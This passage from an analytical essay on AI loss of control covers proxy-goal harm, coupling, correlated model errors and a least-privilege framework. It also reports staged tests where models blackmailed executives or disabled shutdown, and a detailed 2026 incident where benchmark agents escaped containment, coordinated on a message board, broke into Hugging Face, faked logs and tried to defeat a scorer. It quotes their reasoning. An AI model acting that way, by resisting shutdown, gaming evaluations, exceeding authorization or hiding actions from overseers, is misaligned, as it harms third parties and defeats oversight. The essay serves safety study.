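| The group is only as good as its weakest service | 20% | 50% | 100% |

With a plain sum, welfare is linear. A unit of money may do as much good in one place as another, or twice as much, but that ratio stays the same however much money has already moved. Harm therefore either grows in proportion to control or doesn't appear at all. If the omitted services were worth less per unit than the others, the agent would increase welfare by moving money out of them.

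The last two rows describe services that depend on one another. Surgeons can't operate without nurses and saline, however large their budget, so when one service has nothing left, the others stop too. A real hospital is probably somewhere between the first row and these two. The harm from a mistake grows faster than control if returns diminish or if services depend on each other in this multiplying way. Both conditions are common in organizations, but neither always holds.

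The effect also depends on how the budget is split at the start. The even split was already the best one under the square-root rule, so the agent could only make things worse. Suppose instead that surgery and clinics begin with 16 units each and the other two services with 34 each. Welfare then rises until the agent has moved about a quarter of the omitted budgets. It falls back to its starting level at 53%, and with full control it ends up 28% lower than at the start. A board that tested the agent on a small share of the budget would see real improvement and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect further gains from giving it more control.

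### The remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and then combine them. The first is to require the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the hospital, the agent could move money between surgery and clinics but would have to leave standby staff and stores alone. But the board has to know what to protect, and if it had a complete list of what it cared about, it could have put that list in the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this will be hard to do reliably.

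The second remedy is for the person to check the world at regular intervals and then give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. Regular checks alone don't prevent the worst case, in which the machine does enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore also relies on the assumption that the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from omitted attributes only to use them on the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, small changes then improve things overall. The person can repeat these small improvements as long as the machine doesn't move too far between checks. The limit is on its speed multiplied by the interval, so a machine that works ten times as fast needs checks ten times as often.

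With both remedies, the process reaches the best possible allocation. At each check, the person names the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the machine trades between them while holding everything else fixed. This relies on the machine not interfering with the checks.

### How fast, and for how long

The budget model gives the final loss if nobody intervenes. Usually someone does, and the damage then depends on five factors, which changed greatly between the hospital agent's first and third years.

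| Factor | First year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach: what it can affect | Nothing without the finance director | Budgets, rotas, vacant posts and supplier contracts at six hospitals |
| Speed: how quickly it acts | One proposal a month | Hundreds of actions between board meetings |
| Time to notice | Before any money moves, if she reads the proposal | Up to the next flu season |
| Time to stop | As long as it takes to say no | An afternoon |
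| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse | Ten months to rebuild the reserves |

Reach and speed together set a rate of loss, and the two times set how long it lasts. This gives a rough bound:

loss ≤ highest rate of loss × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can cancel at most $40,000 worth of reserves a day, the board checks the reserves every 30 days, and the IT department needs two days to withdraw the agent's access. The most the agent can cancel before it loses access is 32 days × $40,000, or $1.28 million. Weekly checks would reduce this to $360,000. Keeping the 30-day checks but withdrawing access instantly would reduce it by only $80,000, so it makes sense for the board to shorten the time between checks first.

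The delays can vary widely in length. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that people could lose control of an AI system instantly or over years. When the loss is slow, nearly all of the delay is the time people take to notice it, because no single week looks like an emergency.

An accident at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, shows the opposite case. Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders and send them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. In late July, a technician had put new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the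 switch for that function, so on the eighth server the switch turned the old function back on. The function had once counted completed trades so that it could stop when an order was full. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the code in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders after customers' orders were full. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

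Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, which helps to estimate what a quicker stop would have saved. If Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at that rate. The true figure would probably have been lower, because the rate seems to have risen over time. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The bound therefore has to use the highest rate the system could reach, including after a botched repair.

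In about the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails about the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions piling up as soon as trading began. They looked for the cause while the router stayed connected, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were collecting, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of stock it had bought or sold short by mistake. At the average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

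Knight's router was ordinary software, with no goal of its own and nothing anyone would call intelligence. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case supports the claim that reach and speed make a mistake worse, but it is not evidence about whether a more capable system would make the same mistake.

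The bound leaves out harm that continues after the stop. Knight was able to close its unwanted positions, at a cost of about 7% of their value. In the hospital group's case, the bound doesn't count any harm to patients during the ten months of rebuilding.

### Tight coupling

How far a mistake spreads also depends on how much room the system's surroundings leave for people to respond. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* distinguishes tightly coupled systems from loosely coupled ones. In a tightly coupled system, steps can't wait, must happen in a fixed order and can reach their goal in only one way. Supplies and staff have little slack, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers included. A dam is tightly coupled because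 nobody can delay the water if it cracks. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute that nobody planned for, such as another teacher when one falls ill.

Perrow treats coupling and complexity as separate properties. A system is complex in his sense if its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Complexity confuses the operators, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what is happening. The operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the four failures there, but the combination misled them, and their trained response made the accident worse.

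AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book on a US government patient-safety website, suggests that many health care organizations are complex in this sense but only hospitals are tightly coupled. The hospital agent makes its hospitals even more tightly coupled by cutting the standby nurses, spare saline and second supplier that gave them slack. When it later makes another mistake, such as a late delivery or a gap in a rota, the hospitals no longer have that slack to absorb it. The bound above doesn't capture this because it assumes a fixed rate of loss, and the agent is raising that rate.

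Perrow also gives evidence against expecting catastrophe everywhere. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses was different. The computer failures feared at the start of 2000 did occur in places, but they stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought, although he credits the enormous repair effort beforehand as well. So a mistake may do less harm under broad control of a loosely coupled organization than under narrow control of a tightly coupled one.

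### Whether a more capable system makes fewer mistakes

Total harm might fall as control grows, even though each error is worse, if organizations give more control to agents that err less often. Expected harm is the probability of an error times its severity. Suppose the board wants to let the agent move all of the omitted budgets instead of half. In the square-root example, the loss from the flawed goal rises from 3.4% to 29%, so the flaw has to be 8.6 times less likely for the expected loss to stay the same. It might well be, but the board needs evidence of that, and a general assurance that the new version is much better isn't enough.

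*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released in the 24 months to mid-2026. Each model attempted tasks from two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service, five times each. Accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability measure covers consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

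The results on rule-breaking were better. In the customer-service tasks, the newest models were much less likely to break rules, such as by changing a booking without authorization. Most of the remaining violations were mild, but rare severe ones still occurred. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would get an excellent average. The customer-service results cover only 26 tasks, and another AI model judged the violations, so they can't show how often severe failures happen in a large deployment.

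Greater capability helps most with slips, such as reading 1,200 beds as 120. It doesn't help in the same way when a goal leaves something out, because a more capable agent takes more resources from the services the goal omits. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a 2022 experimental finding that more capable agents often achieve a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

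Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the worst outcomes come from competence. Their example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software, with a goal based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted, so it would do little harm. A very competent agent would notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the thresholds that trigger them, and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages would become less frequent, but eventually there would be a catastrophic blackout.

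They also prove that a fixed goal which judges only outcomes needs a minimum amount of information to be safe. In their simplest case, the minimum is

bits ≥ D / p

where p is the chance that any given outcome is attainable, and D measures the gap between how often the designer needs a safe outcome and how often one would come up by luck. The 1/p is there because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't bring it about, so the goal has to cover many alternatives.

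How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a safe one at least half the time, D is about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is only about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and multiplying that by millions or billions of alternatives. Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another, although an extension allows for groups of outcomes that share a value. People generalize from one case to the next, and AI systems do too, at least partly. The theorem is a strong argument against trusting a very capable optimizer with a fixed goal specified in little detail, but it doesn't establish that today's systems are such optimizers. Marklund and colleagues themselves say that systems with fixed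 parameters don't explicitly optimize such a goal once deployed.

A second, more encouraging result is called Goldilocks' Law. Even a goal that carries very little information can do better than no agent at all, provided the agent optimizes gently enough and some ways of acting without information turn out better than others. The hospital with the uneven starting budget shows a similar pattern, since a quarter of the control does good but full control does harm.

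### When backups cap the loss

Redundancy works if the faulty system can't control the backup and the backup doesn't share its fault. If the board guarantees that standby staff and stores get at least 80% of their budgets, welfare in the square-root example can't fall by more than 0.5%, however flawed the agent's goal is. A second saline supplier offers similar protection when the first one fails, as long as the agent can't cancel the second supplier's contract.

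One repair put the same fault on all eight of Knight's servers, so they did not serve as backups for one another. Safety features can also cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown in 1966 at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. *Normal Accidents* (Princeton University Press) mentions that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

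Perrow concluded that some dangerous systems should be scaled back sharply or shut down. Dulac and colleagues think he was too pessimistic because he considered hardly any engineering remedies besides redundancy. They prefer to simplify systems and loosen the coupling between their parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers and keeps enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time. For the hospital group, this might mean six separate budgets with limited transfers between them, so that an error at one hospital stays there. Looser coupling sacrifices some of the efficiency that an agent with a cost target is meant to find.

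### Many agents that share one model

Using a separate agent for each hospital, instead of one for all six, adds more safety the more independently the agents fail. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of leaving its hospital short in a given winter. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all six fail in the same winter is 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million. If they run on the same model and always fail together, the chance is one in 20.

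The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and sharing a model lowers the chance that at least one hospital runs short in a given winter from 26% to 5%. But a hospital that runs short alone can borrow saline and nurses from the other five, which is impossible when all six run short at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes the general point to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization using it and still leave everyone worse off because their failures are correlated.

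Buying AI models from different companies protects against shared mistakes less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures.

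Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

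*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that findings of correlated errors between models are fragile. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students can fail the same exam questions without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also found that this correction can hide a blind spot shared by all the models, because they had to infer difficulty from the models' answers, which makes the questions in the blind spot look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models on their own, they found almost no correlation beyond what difficulty explained. It appeared only when they added more varied models to the comparison.

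Six agents might fail together because they share a design or because the winter was hard for any agent to predict. The hospitals run out of saline in both cases, but a different model helps only with the first cause. A third cause would not show up in any of these studies of models. If six hospitals buy six unrelated models and tell each one to lower the cost per treated patient, cutting the standby nurses would help all six meet that goal.

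## What experiments and the incidents of 2026 show

To learn how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, researchers have to put them in such situations and watch. Until 2026, they mostly did this with staged tests, which critics could fairly call contrived. In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into real systems without permission. In the largest case, investigators could read the agents' messages to one another and the reasoning they wrote down before acting.

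### Staged tests

In the best-known test, a language model managed the e-mail of a fictional company. Lynch, Wright and colleagues ran the test for the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The model read in the e-mails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In many runs, it threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did it in 80%.

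The models in these runs faced two pressures, the planned replacement and a company strategy that conflicted with the goal in their instructions. Either pressure alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. With neither, the blackmail almost disappeared. The test therefore found a response to particular incentives, which is a weaker finding than a general tendency to seek power. Explicit instructions against the harmful behaviour made it rarer but didn't end it.

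Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of their experiment was its setup. They had left the model almost no harmless way to protect its goal, and they had put the affair in plain view, which a model might have taken as a cue. They also had Claude Opus 4 judge whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This may mean that staged tests understate the danger, but the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have affected whether it blackmailed.

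*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Those researchers based large claims on striking anecdotes, often without control conditions, and too readily saw human traits in their animals. The comparison is a little harsh on the blackmail study, which did have control conditions, but it fits much of the press coverage.

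A system can also take control in a smaller way, by staying on when people want it off. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* by giving models a series of easy arithmetic problems and, partway through, a notice that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown and kept working. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs, and an instruction to allow the shutdown cut that to 7.

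Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) suspected that the models were confused. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they argued that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and no indication of which took priority. When the researchers added that the shutdown came first, the models they tested complied. Clearer wording also helped in later tests by Schlatter and colleagues, but some models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

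A model could behave this way without caring about its own existence, if it treated the shutdown as just another obstacle to finishing the last arithmetic problem. The off switch fails in either case, but that kind of confusion is easier to fix than a desire to survive.

Some evaluations from 2026 look at whether agents cheat when they can't make progress honestly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model in a recent set of hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had reported in May 2026 that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

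### Whether failures point in one direction

A system that fails may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be flailing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts. In the simplest form,

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The study defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no common direction.

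Suppose the hospital agent should order 1,000 bags of saline. If it orders 600 every time, the error is all bias. If it orders 600 half the time and 1,400 the other half, its average is right and the error is all variance. The squared error is 160,000 in both cases, but only the first pattern looks like a wrong goal. Averaging several orders would reduce the error only in the second case.

Across multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and other tests, the models' failures became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

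I̶f this is right, it weakens the classic picture of a single-minded machine.

But a model's incoherence can rise even when both its bias and its variance fall. If a newer model cuts squared bias from 90 to 10 and variance from 10 to 5, its incoherence rises from 10% to 33%. A small steady bias may also do an organization more harm than a large random error, because its effects add up over hundreds of actions, while random errors partly cancel. An industrial accident can also be very large, as Knight Capital's was, even though it lasted only 45 minutes.

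### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but let them install software from an internal package store.

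OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many of these may be impossible, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken with the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass, and the package store was one of the few things they could reach.

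The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training the models:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team notices some of the messages and the forbidden access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store. |
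| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the benchmark and decide that they needn't stop the run. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the store. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the messages, and resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them. |
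| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until the company locks them out. |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own systems and eventually gain administrator access to a research cluster. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and most never found the board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 that did. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers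 could also use.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag, or answer, for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they concluded from it that a scorer would go through their logs and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their logs or interfere with the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

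OpenAI had never installed that check. The flags the agents had calculated would have passed, and they did all of this, in OpenAI's words, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

OpenAI says in its technical report that, during the intrusion, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one server, collected credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal as a base, and an account at another company to store files.

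The known damage is much smaller than the access gained would have allowed. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or software supply chain, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, though the company was still checking at the time whether the breach had affected customer data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

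This did not meet Bengio and colleagues' narrow definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. The alert that led OpenAI to act came 68 days after the first note.

### How the agents behaved

Most agents that saw the attack joined it. Of 533 that were on the board beforehand, over 90% took part, and many wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

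The agents also took permission from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that balked at running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and went ahead. Some agents refused outright. One wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" after reading about the break-in. When an agent suggested e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another agent, apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering.

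None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling one and found between three and six. Some of these wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they saw no way to do it.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. This complicates the idea that such systems will protect themselves above all. One agent, which still had a large budget, hesitated and came under pressure from the others. It thought it had already spoiled its own chance of passing, and concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The instrumental convergence thesis, unlike an instinct for survival, would predict this reasoning, because it implies that an agent values continuing to run only while that serves its task.

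Deception was common and mostly aimed at the automated scorer. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain faked records of commands, though all the fakes they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts OpenAI handed over, unless the two statements are about different logs.

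Over 90% of the agents made the same wrong choice, which looks like what Hägele and colleagues call bias, or systematic error. But these agents were reading the same board, so they weren't independent runs, and much of what they did was incoherent. They overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and claimed to find patterns in random crashes, which other agents soon disproved. They spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. A group of agents can evidently gain administrator access to another company's servers even when much of its behavior is incoherent.

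### Why they went so far

OpenAI and the outside investigators give somewhat different accounts of the agents' motive, though in both the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI stresses that the agents wanted to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its labels, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, but 89 also mentioned solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

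For the wider argument, it matters more that 66 of the 100 expressed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in general. Some agents wrote that gaining broadly useful capabilities would help their peers, without any clear idea of how. This resembles instrumental convergence, since agents with different tasks sought the same means. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tasks were all of one kind, the agents expected the same scorer, and nearly all of them ran on the same model. We can't infer from the incident what agents with quite different goals would have done.

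Training can teach a capable system to seek more access. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. The agent gained administrator rights over the machine, changed the time directly and earned a reward for it. Thorstad has suggested that only very simple systems learn the wrong thing in this way, but this system was more complex.

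The tendency also depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers get. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents would still see some cases.

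Carlsmith's checklist fits the case fairly well. The agents had days to work, so they had time to benefit from what they took. An agent with an impossible task had nothing to gain from behaving well. The hospital agent could end up in the same position if a bad winter made it impossible to cut costs without lengthening waits and the board hadn't told it that it could report failure.

### Other escapes in 2026

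OpenAI had a second escape in September, and by then its competitors had also disclosed incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

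These models had been misinformed about where they were, so they had a better excuse than OpenAI's agents. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to the Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Wijk and colleagues write that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

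Several companies had the same kind of accident within a few months, so it is hard to blame one careless laboratory or one odd model. But all of these cases come from tests in which people had asked a model to hack something. They provide little evidence about how often an agent that pays bills or writes rotas would do the same.

### Three readings of the Hugging Face case

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* takes the same view. This is hard to dispute as a claim about what agents can do. But OpenAI has reasons to prefer the term, since it makes the incident sound like news about the whole field rather than one company's mistake in running an unsupervised test with impossible tasks.

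Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the system hadn't run amok, but had a task to do and "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* reports similar views from other experts. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, goes further, arguing that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get around restrictions and hack servers, so the case revealed only OpenAI's sloppiness, not a surprising new capability.

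The agents' reasoning supports Woodward on the motive, and it supports Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who told the same magazine that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Newport has a point about the sloppiness, but his other claim now looks weaker. OpenAI asked each agent to break into one designated program on its own, not to join hundreds of others in dividing up the work and attacking a third party.

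The behavior is just as dangerous if we call it cheating. In this case, agents took administrator access at two companies merely to pass a test.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, has the most alarming reading. In a post that Platformer quotes, she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is judging how close the incident came to a takeover, not how likely one is. She compares it with the much smaller cheats of six months earlier and thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. She expected agents to be capable of setting up such an operation within about six months, by around the end of February 2027.

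Some details support her. One agent that was running out of budget wrote up its findings for a successor with the same task, and the successor later directed hundreds of other agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Access can therefore outlast the agents that obtained it, even if no single agent plans for that.

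Cotra's forecast is weakest at the step from cheating to a lasting operation. One of the main coordinators seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face because it found no link to its own test, although its run also ended around then. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some noted that their access had stopped working and waited. The published record doesn't show agents trying to stay in place for its own sake, or pursuing anything beyond the benchmark and the success of their peers. The forecast requires that to change, and nobody can measure how far away the change is.

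### Limits of the investigation

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and had the right to remove non-public information. The scope excluded the training runs in May and the week in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The public has only OpenAI's account of that week, which matters most to Cotra's argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that agents set up a lasting hidden presence or copied their own model out of the company, but he points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out either.

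The investigators couldn't run the main research model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They estimate that they saw a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model lied to them, though they saw no specific case of it. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since they rest on large datasets that the team could test by tracing samples, but the percentages for motives and deception are less reliable.

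The agreed questions also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse, and the transcripts contain only hints. One agent realized that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, wrote that this posed serious ethical risks, and held off, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

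## Deciding how much control to give an AI system

OpenAI let its agents use a package store so they could install software, but the agents also used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An institution can look for unintended uses like these before it gives an agent any control, mostly with methods that safety engineers and computer security teams already apply to people and ordinary software.

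Suppose that after the flu season the hospital group's board starts again with a narrower agent, which only buys supplies for the six hospitals. The board could decide what to give it in this order:

1. List everything the agent can reach, including logins, tools, databases and people it can write to.
2. For each item, write down separately what the agent has permission to do and what else the item makes it able to do.
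3. Work out the worst credible result of each of those actions.
4. Grant the least that the task needs, and block the rest.
5. Widen one permission at a time as evidence comes in, and go back through the list each time.

It is tempting to begin with step 4, because the board already knows what it wants the agent to do. But then it limits only the access that somebody happened to think of. For the purchasing agent, steps 1 to 3 might produce a table like this:

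| What the agent can reach | Permission | Other affordances | Worst credible result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering system | Order from approved suppliers | Order any item in any quantity | The group pays for a warehouse of goods nobody needs |
| Supplier records | Read prices and delivery times | Change a supplier's bank details | Payments go to a stranger |
| E-mail account | Ask suppliers about deliveries | Agree to terms on the group's behalf | A bad contract binds the group for years |
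| Stock database | Read stock levels | Overwrite them | Wards count on saline that doesn't exist |

A result counts as credible if a single fault, combined with the access the agent actually has, could cause it. A software fault or a convincing e-mail from a fraudster could lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details, so the board doesn't have to decide whether the agent would ever want to make that change.

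### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues turn this kind of list into a framework for companies and governments. They think such a framework would ideally start from a system's capabilities and tendencies. But researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. The framework therefore covers the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people outside the system decide.

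Dhar and Sedoc (2026) take a similar view in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, after several years of building DBOT, a group of agents that values companies' shares. They think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the technology itself, and they want legislation and companies' own monitoring to limit how people use it.

A deployment context combines a use case with an environment. An AI system that transcribes a military archive works in the same environment as one that helps to select targets, but Stix and colleagues regard only the targeting system's context as high-stakes. They call a context high-stakes when a malfunction would probably have severe effects and when complexity and lack of time would let it spread, as in Perrow's tightly coupled systems. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.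 They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. European Union cybersecurity rules list health among the most critical sectors, so a hospital is a sensitive environment, but an agent that buys printer paper for a hospital is in a much safer context than one that buys saline.

Stix and colleagues recommend that an organisation ask whether the task needs each affordance, and then think through every action that affordance could enable. For permissions, they rely on least privilege, a long-established principle of computer security under which a user or program gets only the access its job requires. They also warn that each new permission can reduce what people see. If an agent may run any code on a machine, nobody checks its individual actions any more.

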